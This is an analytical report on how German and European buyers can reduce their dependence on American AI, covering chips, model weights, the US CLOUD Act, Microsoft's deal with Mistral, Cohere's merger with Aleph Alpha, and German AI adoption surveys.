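The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations the government had approved, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. OpenAI also temporarily limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

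Few German companies are likely to have lost much, because Fable 5 was three days old and they could go back to an older model. But the order took effect immediately, and the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Buying access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would not have helped, because the models also disappeared from their clouds. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can extend to a company's internal tools and agents if they pass requests to a restricted model.

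T-Systems' customers face the same risk if they choose one of the many models in its catalogue that run on Microsoft's or Google's computers.

### What would stop, and how soon

| Layer | American link | If the link were cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them | Installed chips keep running, but replacements and expansion stop |
| Data centre | Nvidia reportedly pays for the Munich chips | Telekom still has the machines, perhaps with a legal dispute over them |
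| Model weights | None, once the customer or host has a copy | The model keeps working |
| Software | Nvidia's drivers and programming tools | Installed copies keep working without updates |
| Capital | American shareholders and Microsoft's contract | Running models are unaffected, but Mistral has less money for new ones |

Nvidia's chips can run without Nvidia's approval. The company said in 2025 that they contain no remote off switch, although customers cannot easily verify this. If 5% of the chips in Munich failed each year and Telekom could replace none of them, about 77% would still be working after five years. The expansion is more vulnerable because it needs new chips, and a start-up such as Sparxity is unlikely to be able to replace Nvidia's supply soon.

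The US government has already considered limiting chip exports to friendly countries. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to much of the world, including several EU members, though not Germany or France. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

A chip embargo would hurt Mistral sooner than its customers, because Mistral needs new chips to train better models. Customers could keep using the models they had, but those models would fall behind American ones. A model last updated in 2026 could still read invoices in 2029, but it would probably be a poor choice for programming.

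The weights are the safest layer because the serving program loads them from a disk and runs them without contacting Mistral or checking an account. Customers would still be safer keeping their own copy, because Mistral publishes its weights on Hugging Face, an American company that might have to block downloads. The 2025 rule would also have controlled some very large closed models, including certain ones trained abroad on American chips, but it exempted models with published weights.

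T-Systems could test a customer's system by disconnecting it from the internet for a day. The model would keep working, but other parts of the system might fail, such as a login service that Microsoft runs or a web search tool. Many German companies also keep their documents in American cloud software. If they lost access to it, the model would still work but would have no documents to search.

A software cutoff would cause damage over months. Programs use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source programming system. Installed copies would still run, but nobody outside Nvidia could easily fix a security flaw in them, and a future model might need a newer version. vLLM, the serving program that Mistral recommends, is open source, so European programmers could maintain it.

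In a factsheet for the Mobile World Congress trade fair, Deutsche Telekom (2026) glossed over the Industrial AI Cloud's reliance on US technology, promising "hyperscaler power without dependency" and, in the same line, "cutting-edge NVIDIA technology". Elsewhere, the company more accurately describes its approach as combining international technology with European control.

The factsheet also calls the service "owned and operated by Telekom". But Nvidia reportedly pays for the chips, and if Nvidia also owns them, the US government could order it to end the arrangement. A long court case would be more likely than a sudden shutdown, because T-Systems has the exclusive right to use the chips and Nvidia could not remove thousands of them from a locked building in Munich overnight. A customer that depends on the site should still ask who owns the hardware.

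### What the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand

A service can keep running without its data staying private. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data stored abroad from any service provider "subject to US jurisdiction", as *Initial legal assessment of the impact of the US CLOUD Act* (2019), by the EU data protection bodies EDPB and EDPS, explains. The Act ended a court dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Deutsche Telekom presents it to business customers as a risk of using providers from outside Europe.

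The most detailed German analysis is a legal opinion that the interior ministry commissioned from the University of Cologne in March 2025. A partly redacted version became public that December through a freedom of information request.

According to the opinion, the Act covers providers that carry electronic communications and providers that offer the public computer storage or processing. An AI service that customers send text to would probably count as one or the other. Investigators can demand the contents of messages and of documents stored in the cloud, but they need a warrant based on probable cause for recent messages. They can obtain user records more easily.

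A company that receives an American order for data must hand over what it controls, largely regardless of where the server is, and American courts interpret control broadly. One court found that an executive who could have records sent to head office for business purposes could also have them sent there for the government. An American parent company can normally give its German subsidiary such instructions, so American authorities can demand data held in a Microsoft, Amazon or Google data centre in Frankfurt.

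Foreign law offers only limited protection. In 1968, a court made an American bank hand over records from its German branch, even though the bank risked civil claims in Germany. The CLOUD Act lets providers formally object to an order that would break another country's law, but only if that country has signed an agreement with the United States. So far, only the United Kingdom and Australia have done so, according to datenrecht, a Swiss legal site. Where there is no agreement, providers can still ask the court to weigh the two countries' interests, but the judge has wide discretion.

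A provider could encrypt stored files and leave the only key with the customer. The Cologne author thinks such a provider would probably not control the data in the legal sense, but might face penalties if it had a duty to preserve evidence. Encryption is less useful for AI than for storage, because a model normally has to work on readable text.

Some lawyers think people exaggerate the danger. A Mondaq briefing for Swiss authorities stresses the constitutional limits on these orders and argues against a general ban on American clouds. A law about criminal evidence poses little risk to a manufacturer that no prosecutor is investigating, but more to a bank, a defence supplier or a public authority whose files might interest American investigators.

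### Whether Telekom and Mistral are within reach

T-Mobile US has to obey American orders to hand over its own data. But Deutsche Telekom controls T-Mobile US, and a subsidiary cannot normally order its parent to send it files from Munich. An American court seeking those files would therefore need authority over Deutsche Telekom or T-Systems directly.

The closest precedent in the Cologne opinion is *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), in which an Argentine woman sued the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina. The US Supreme Court ruled that the car sales of Daimler's American subsidiary did not give a Californian court general authority over the parent. By the same reasoning, owning most of T-Mobile US does not on its own give American courts general authority over Telekom. The result might be different if Telekom itself ran a branch in the United States.

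A court can also claim authority over a company more narrowly, in cases that arise from its dealings with Americans. Scrutinizer, a German IT company with no American office, had 156 American customers, who paid it just under $200,000. A federal appeals court decided in 2018 that these sales were enough for an American competitor to sue it in the United States. The Cologne author infers that a cloud provider might come under American authority simply by serving American customers, if the case concerns that service. A German hospital's files in Munich would have little connection with such sales.

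Mistral is more exposed than T-Systems when it holds the data itself. It says it has a strong presence in the United States, and it offers to process requests there. A customer that chose processing in Europe would still lose much of the benefit if one of Mistral's subcontractors processed the data in the United States.

When T-Systems runs a Mistral model in Munich, however, Mistral does not receive the customer's text and so cannot hand it over, which is an advantage of dividing the work between the two companies. If the model ran on the customer's own computers, T-Systems would not have the data either, unless its staff needed access for maintenance.

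The opinion is about legal powers, but governments can also apply pressure in other ways. T-Mobile US brings in more than half of Telekom's revenue, and it needs federal approval for radio spectrum and large takeovers. American officials could use those approvals to put pressure on Telekom without a court order. Nothing public suggests that this has happened with customer data, but a smaller German host with no American business would be harder to pressure.

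The intelligence agencies have separate powers. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they could require providers to hand over foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. A secret court approved the programme once a year. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to cover data centres, and according to the Cologne opinion, the new wording might even include hairdressers and launderettes. When the opinion was written, Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026.

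Another order, from 1981, lets the agencies collect data abroad by exploiting security flaws, without the provider's help. Having a German owner doesn't protect against that, so customers with very sensitive data need good security as well as a European supplier.

### Microsoft's agreement with Mistral

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips in Europe, and Microsoft has committed to using part of the capacity. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company did not buy any new shares.

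The agreement also gives Mistral more places to sell its models. Microsoft added Medium 3.5 and the document reader OCR 4 to Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, its tool for making assistants. Customers can run Mistral's open models on Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud software that runs on their own machines, even with no outside connection. The companies plan to look for customers together and will pay for trial projects. Mistral has since deprecated Medium 3.5, so customers who built on it in July may soon have to change models.

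Dastin reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Azure customers would be able to use Mistral's French data centres, which would give regulated industries an alternative to infrastructure under American control. The alternative would be only partial, because if a customer buys the service from Microsoft and Microsoft can retrieve the data, the CLOUD Act could apply even though Mistral owns the building. A customer who buys directly from Mistral avoids that problem.

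Critics can reasonably call Mistral's agreement with Microsoft a form of dependence. Mensch would not disclose the terms, but "billions" implies at least $2 billion. If Microsoft paid that amount over five years, it would pay $400 million a year, equal to 40% of the annual recurring revenue Mistral expects to reach by the end of 2026. If Microsoft withdrew, by choice or on US government orders, Mistral would have to find new customers for the chips while still repaying its loans.

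But Microsoft is also a paying customer, and its money is helping to build data centres in Europe. If Microsoft left, the chips would stay in Europe, and Mistral could rent them to someone else. Nothing in the announcement gives Microsoft a say in how Mistral licenses its models or whom it sells them to. Nick Patience, an analyst at Futurum, thinks Microsoft wants capacity and choice as much as sovereignty. In *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (2026), he notes that the company presented the arrangement as one option among several.

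For Telekom's customers, the second reading is more convincing in the short term. If Microsoft cancelled its contract with Mistral, a model running in Munich would keep working. But Mistral might then have less to spend on its next model, or might change its prices and licences to make up for the lost revenue.

### American and Korean shareholders

Mistral also has foreign shareholders, many of them American, but a shareholder with a few percent cannot shut down a model or order Mistral to hand over a customer's files. Under the test in the Cologne opinion, such a shareholder would not normally control the data either.

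Nvidia has more influence over Mistral as a supplier than as a shareholder. If it delivered its newest chips to Mistral six months late, Mistral would fall further behind. Nvidia would then lose money as an investor, so its shareholding may make Mistral's supply a little safer. But Nvidia would have to obey an American export ban, whatever its interests as an investor.

Samsung, which makes memory chips and phones, led the Series D. Its money makes Mistral less reliant on American investors but no more European. Samsung too sells heavily in the United States, so it might prefer not to defend Mistral in a dispute with Washington. It may have bought almost 5% of Mistral, but even that stake would be far too small to change the company's direction without other shareholders' support.

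A takeover by an American company would change much more, because it would bring Mistral's data under the control of an American parent. The buyer could also stop publishing the weights of new models, though customers would keep the models they had already downloaded. The French government can block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI, so the sale would need its consent. Mistral's continuing need for money is a slower risk, because the company plans to build far more than it has raised funds for, and the largest pools of investment capital are American.

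### The Commission's sovereignty test

In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases. It sets eight weighted objectives and grades services from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (complete EU control). At level 1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At level 2, it is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain. At level 3, foreign suppliers have only marginal control. A buyer can set a minimum level for each objective, then use the weighted score to compare the bids that pass.

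The table uses the eight objectives to compare the same open-weight Mistral model hosted in two places. The judgements are estimates because the Commission has not published an assessment of either arrangement.

| Objective | Weight | Telekom's Munich data centre | American cloud's data centre in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and strategic control | 15% | German company | American company |
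| Law and jurisdiction | 10% | EU law, with some indirect American exposure | EU law and the CLOUD Act |
| Control of data and AI | 10% | European host and model | American host, European model |
| Ability to operate independently | 15% | German staff run the service | Depends on the American parent |
| Supply chain | 20% | Nvidia chips | American chips |
| Open technology | 15% | Open weights on partly closed software | Open weights on a mostly closed platform |
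| Security and compliance | 10% | Security team under European control | European certificates, American parent |
| Environment | 5% | Renewable electricity | Varies by site |

Munich is clearly better on ownership, law and independent operation, which together make up 40% of the score. It has a smaller advantage on data, technology and security, worth another 35%. On the remaining 25%, the two depend on America almost equally. This part includes the supply chain, the objective with the greatest weight.

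Munich would probably reach level 3 on several objectives but no more than level 2 on the supply chain. The American cloud would probably get level 1 for ownership and law, even if it ran a French model. A buyer that demanded level 3 on everything would have to reject both. Almost any large AI service would fail this test today, because nearly all depend on American chips.

Running the model on premises would improve the results for data and independent operation, but the customer would still have to buy chips from the same suppliers. An American cloud could also do better than the table suggests if it ran disconnected on the customer's own machines, as Azure Local can. It would then keep working for a while after a sudden cut-off, although Microsoft would still control the updates.

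### What public buyers may require

The framework does not oblige German authorities to buy European services. The EU's 2014 procurement directive and the German laws based on it require them to treat bidders equally. American companies can often bid on the same terms, either under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement or through their European subsidiaries, so a city could not usually exclude Microsoft just because it is American.

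It could, however, set conditions that suit the contract, provided it can justify them and applies them to every bidder. For police records, it might require that no foreign government can order the host to disclose data and that the system keeps running without outside connections. Those conditions might be excessive for a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection. There are also exceptions for defence and essential security interests.

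The Commission has promised to revise the directive and give European suppliers preference in strategic sectors. It has also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, which could set common requirements for public purchases of cloud services. Until such laws take effect, each authority has to decide how much sovereignty it needs and write that into its tender.

Federal, state and local authorities in Germany can already buy Telekom's T Cloud Public through a framework agreement for cloud and AI services. GovTech Deutschland awarded the agreement to the IT company Bechtle, and T Cloud Public joined it in May 2026 (T-Systems, 2026). If T-Systems offered more of Mistral's models on T Cloud Public, authorities might be able to use them without running a full tender of their own.

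## Who competes for the same German customers, and will they buy?

The closest rival to Telekom and Mistral is an alliance of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, the German AI company Aleph Alpha and the Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell what they call sovereign cloud services in Germany, and can offer stronger models. German companies say in surveys that they want European suppliers, but they still buy most of their cloud services from American ones.

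### Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells to companies and governments rather than consumers. Its main products are the Command family of language models and North, an AI assistant for office work (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Customers can run Cohere's technology on their own computers, even in fully isolated networks. These private installations already offer the kind of control that Telekom and Mistral are promising, and the investor research site Sacra estimates that they bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue.

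Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, builds small language models for companies and public authorities and helps them put the models into operation. It was once the best-known hope for a German rival to OpenAI, but its 2023 revenue was below €1 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). The same report says it had moved from developing leading models to making software that connects AI to customers' systems. ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* names Deutsche Bank, SAP, Bosch and the Schwarz Group as customers, apparently of Aleph Alpha. The Schwarz Group is also a shareholder.

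Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced plans to merge on 24 April 2026 and signed a binding agreement on 16 September. Cohere said the deal still needed final regulatory approval, and that the combined company would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and more than 1,000 employees. Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reported that the companies expected to complete the deal later in the year. By late October the news agency dpa wrote as though Cohere already had its Berlin headquarters, but that doesn't establish that the merger was complete.

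Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but a source told Soltys's publication that Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha. The news site Claw Times reports that Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, which supports the source's description. German customers would therefore be buying from a mostly Canadian company with a large German office.

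### How much the Schwarz Group is paying

The Schwarz Group has published only one amount, €500 million. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), a release from its technology arm, Schwarz Digits, describes this as a "structured financing commitment" to Cohere's Series E, which the group intended to lead. The release converts the sum to about $600 million, and the same figure appeared when Cohere announced the round on 29 October.

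On that day, dpa first put "billions" in its headline about the Schwarz Group's investment. It then issued a correction, which BÖRSE ONLINE carried, because nobody had disclosed how much each investor was paying. The billions were the total for the whole round. The Schwarz Group may have added to its original pledge, but nothing published shows that it did.

Cohere's round is not finished either. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the company has completed a first close, with an initial group of investors signed, and hopes to reach C$7 billion (about $5 billion). Cohere would not say how much it had secured, but its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

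The Schwarz Group is leading Cohere's funding round, but the Canadian government has agreed to put in up to $1.14 billion, almost twice the German pledge. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said Cohere planned to keep its headquarters in the country, and Cohere will also invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. A German authority that chooses Cohere to avoid depending on a foreign government would therefore be choosing a company whose biggest new backer is probably the Canadian government.

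Structured financing is usually more complicated than buying shares for cash, and can include loans that later turn into shares, payments that depend on targets, or credit for services. The Schwarz Group has not published the terms, so some of the €500 million could return to it as payment for computing time.

Aleph Alpha's history is a reason for caution. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including the Schwarz Group, but much of that was research grants and advance orders. That probably explains why Deutscher puts the venture capital it has raised at only about $126 million.

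### The two alliances compared

| | Telekom and Mistral | Schwarz Group and Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| German partner's commitment | €100 million | €500 million |
| Model developer's latest round | €3 billion | Up to C$7 billion, partly closed |
| Value including new money | About $24 billion | About $25.5 billion if the round fills |
| Ownership | French company, Telekom under 0.5% | Canadian company, Aleph Alpha's shareholders about 10% before the new round |
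| Models | Large 4 and Small 4, both open-weight | Command and Aleph Alpha's Kolibri |
| Hosting in Germany | T Cloud for Small 4, joint offer undecided | STACKIT, the Schwarz Group's cloud |
| Public contracts in Germany | Telekom's cloud is in a framework agreement | Aleph Alpha has worked for Baden-Württemberg |

The valuations are close, but Cohere's revenue is smaller. Deutscher, citing CNBC, reports revenue of $240 million for 2025, while 中财网 calls the same figure annual recurring revenue. Dina reports that Cohere's annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. If it was $240 million at the end of 2025 and no higher in September 2025, it would now be roughly $640 million or less. Investors would be paying about 40 times that, compared with 24 times the $1 billion Mistral expects to reach by the end of 2026.

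Cohere's customer count rose 20-fold in a year to 300, so it must have had about 15 a year earlier. Its revenue grew far more slowly, so either the new customers pay much less than the old ones or Cohere has changed how it counts customers.

Neither alliance has the best models. In early October, Aleph Alpha presented Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026). LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) judged that it was not the strongest open-weight reasoning model, and that its advantages were specialisation in German, compliance with European law and efficiency when spread over many machines. Mistral Large 4 also trails the best Chinese open models, but its coding results make it the better-documented choice for programming. To choose between the two for letters from citizens or German legal texts, a buyer would have to test both on the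 same files.

Licences could matter as much as scores. Deutscher calls Command open-source, but Cohere released the weights of an earlier version, Command A, in 2025 for non-commercial use only. A company could study that model freely but would need a contract to use it commercially, whereas it could use Small 4 commercially without one.

The Canadian-German alliance has been clearer about hosting. In its release, Schwarz Digits promises a joint offer on STACKIT and calls that cloud the "technical backbone" of the venture. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) quotes Christian Müller, who helps run Schwarz Digits, on the value of companies keeping the keys to their own data. According to 中财网, the Schwarz Group is also building a German data centre for up to 100,000 AI chips. It too will need customers for that capacity, which is up to five times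 what Telekom would have in Munich if it doubled its present number of chips.

Aleph Alpha's best-known public project in Germany is F13, a text assistant for civil servants in Baden-Württemberg that started in 2023. The state later released the software as open source and made it work with other models, so it is not tied to Aleph Alpha.

### Why a retailer pays five times as much

The Schwarz Group has yearly sales of more than €170 billion, so €500 million is roughly one day's sales. Telekom's €100 million is about a third of its own daily revenue. The two sums buy different things, but neither is a serious financial risk to the company paying it.

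Telekom is one of more than 20 investors in Mistral and has not yet defined the partnership. The Schwarz Group leads Cohere's round, already holds shares in Aleph Alpha, uses Aleph Alpha's products and has secured a place for its own cloud in the combined company's German offer. If all €500 million went into new shares at the October price, the group would get a little over 2% of Cohere, plus the stake from Aleph Alpha. That would still be far from control, and the group's influence comes more from being customer, host and financier at once.

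Telekom has sold telephone lines and computer services to German businesses for decades and can offer a new model to existing customers. The Schwarz Group built its cloud, STACKIT, for its own supermarkets and later opened it to outsiders, so it has more to gain from a well-known AI partner that gives companies a reason to try STACKIT. Its supermarkets can also use the models and some of the chips while outside demand builds.

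The Schwarz Group's larger commitment puts it at greater risk of being tied to the wrong developer. If Cohere's models fell behind, the group would have to tell customers that the company it had promoted as a champion was no longer its best option. Telekom could add another model to its catalogue without much embarrassment. But a customer might reasonably prefer the Schwarz Group, because having more to lose gives it a stronger reason to keep the service going.

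### American clouds sold as sovereign

The American cloud companies have responded to European worries with services that give customers more control over where their data is stored and who can access it, though these services differ a good deal.

| Supplier | Offer in Germany | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, open since January 2026 | German companies owned by Amazon, with staff resident in the EU |
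| Microsoft | Azure in European data centres, with extra checks on access by engineers abroad | Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Azure Local on the customer's own machines | Customer or a service company |
| Microsoft and SAP | Delos Cloud, a separate copy of Microsoft's cloud for the public sector | SAP's subsidiary Delos |
| Google | Air-gapped cloud with no connection to the internet or to Google | Customer or a partner |

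Amazon designed its Brandenburg site to keep working if cut off from the rest of the company's network, and planned to spend €7.8 billion on it by 2040. Delos goes further on ownership because a German company runs the computers, but Microsoft still supplies the software. Google's isolated version gives the operator the most day-to-day independence, but the customer needs Google for updates. Services with an American parent company also carry the legal exposure described earlier, unless the parent cannot reach the data.

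Telekom also competes in this market through its subsidiary T-Systems, which already resells AI models hosted by American companies. In 2021, T-Systems and Google agreed to build a sovereign cloud for Germany in which T-Systems would manage customers' encryption keys. A customer who turns down Mistral could therefore still buy from Telekom.

SAP's partnership with OpenAI is the most direct challenge in the public sector. In September 2025 the two companies announced OpenAI for Germany, a service planned for launch in 2026 through Delos. Civil servants would use OpenAI's models to search records, draft documents and handle routine administration. SAP said it would expand the German infrastructure for AI to 4,000 chips, less than half the number Telekom opened with in Munich. But many authorities already use SAP's software for budgets and personnel files, which makes it easier to add AI to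 their existing work.

These offers give buyers a better model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored more than twice as high as Mistral Large 4 on both the Intelligence Index and the FrontierCode coding test. For programming, the engineering time saved can easily justify a higher price.

The advantage is smaller when an authority only wants to summarise letters, and it depends on which models the sovereign version contains. Suppliers often bring new models to their ordinary clouds first, because a separate cloud needs its own chips, security checks and installation. A buyer should therefore compare Mistral with the American model it can order for its sovereign cloud when it needs one. Google has offered Gemini models on isolated machines since 2025, so some closed American models can run without a connection to America.

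SAP has ties to nearly all the competitors. It works with OpenAI, supplies the applications for Telekom's "Deutschland stack", appears on ITPro's list of customers and has a public-sector project with Mistral. A public authority may end up with whichever model SAP connects best to its existing software, without asking the developers to compete.

### How many German companies use AI

In 2025, three German surveys produced quite different figures for AI use.

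| Survey | Companies covered | Using AI in 2025 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destatis, the federal statistics office | 10 or more employees | 26% | 20% |
| Bitkom, the digital industry association | 20 or more employees | 36% | 20% |
| ifo, an economic research institute | Companies in its regular business survey | 41% | 27% |

The figures differ mostly because the surveys asked different companies in different ways. Destatis covers many small firms, which use AI less, while ifo asks companies that already take part in its business surveys. All three surveys found rapid growth, so current use is probably well above these figures.

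Destatis found that 57% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 36% of those with 50 to 249 and 23% of those with 10 to 49. Telekom's best opportunity is probably the middle group. Large companies can hire their own specialists or buy directly from Mistral, and the smallest will mostly use AI that comes with their accounting or office software.

However, the surveys count a firm as "using AI" whether its marketing department writes advertisements with a chatbot or it has connected a model to its production records. Only the second kind of firm is a likely customer for a custom system, so the surveys overstate the present market for what Telekom and Mistral propose.

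The reasons companies give for not using AI are more encouraging for Telekom. In a 2024 Destatis survey, 71% of firms that had considered AI but were not using it cited a lack of knowledge, 58% unclear legal consequences and 53% concerns about data protection. Far fewer cited cost. T-Systems could help with all three problems by providing staff, contracts and German hosting. Customers would pay for that help whether the model came from Mistral or another company.

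### What companies say they want, and what they buy

Bitkom's 2025 survey on cloud computing found that 78% of companies thought Germany depended too much on American cloud providers, and 82% wanted large German or European providers that could compete with the market leaders. These answers don't show that companies would accept a European supplier weaker than Amazon or Microsoft.

Sales of European cloud services fall far short of the interest customers express in them. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in 2025 that European providers held about 15% of the European cloud market, down from 29% in 2017. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70%. Telekom and SAP were the largest European providers, with about 2% each. The political arguments of 2025 and 2026 may since have persuaded some customers to switch, but switching means rewriting programs and retraining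 staff, so market shares would change slowly even if every company had decided to do it.

German public bodies have made different choices about American software. In May 2025 BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces, signed a contract for two isolated clouds from Google. An organisation with very high security needs therefore accepted American software as long as it could be isolated from outside networks. The state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's office and email programs with open-source ones. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, after one-off costs of about €9 million, so it was not paying extra for independence.

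It is harder to establish whether buyers will pay more for a European supplier. T-Systems charges about four times Mistral's own price for Small 4, but a list price doesn't show how many customers pay it. The chips in Telekom's Munich data centre are better evidence because they sold out and customers signed contracts. But those customers may have wanted available Nvidia chips and nearby technical help as much as German ownership, and many of them bring their own software.

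Cohere gets 85% of its revenue from private installations, which is also evidence that some organisations pay for control. But its named customers, such as the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada and Fujitsu, are mostly outside Germany. The exception is TKMS, the submarine builder from Kiel. It was already competing for a large Canadian submarine order when it began working with Cohere, so it had a political as well as a technical reason to choose a Canadian supplier.

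Sellers' forecasts are much larger than these figures. In its April release, Schwarz Digits cites a McKinsey estimate that sovereign AI needs will account for nearly $600 billion a year of a market worth more than $1 trillion. Mistral's target and the upper estimate for Cohere add up to about $1.6 billion of annual recurring revenue worldwide, less than 0.3% of the $600 billion. The McKinsey estimate must include much besides model developers' sales, such as chips, data centres and national projects.

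### Mistral's customers in Germany

Mistral already has some of the German customers its rivals would like, including BMW, Siemens Energy and the Munich defence company Helsing, which agreed in February 2025 to develop military AI with Mistral. SAP offers its customers a choice of models for their own applications, including Mistral's.

These relationships show that Mistral can win the trust of demanding German companies. How much those companies spend is less clear, because neither side has published contract values and a joint research project can cost a manufacturer very little. The companies are also large and technically capable, the kind of firms that need Telekom least.

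Mistral and SAP have a public administration project with the French and German governments. Germany's digital ministry said ministers from both countries would lead a board to coordinate the two companies' contributions, and all four parties would sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026. The arrangement is open to other European suppliers, so it would not reserve the market for Mistral. A framework agreement sets the rules for later orders but does not guarantee that any authority will place one.

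If the project goes ahead, Mistral could reach German authorities through SAP rather than Telekom. SAP would supply the application, and Mistral's model could run on SAP's infrastructure, Telekom's, or a third party's. Telekom would then have to compete for the hosting, even though it owns shares in Mistral.
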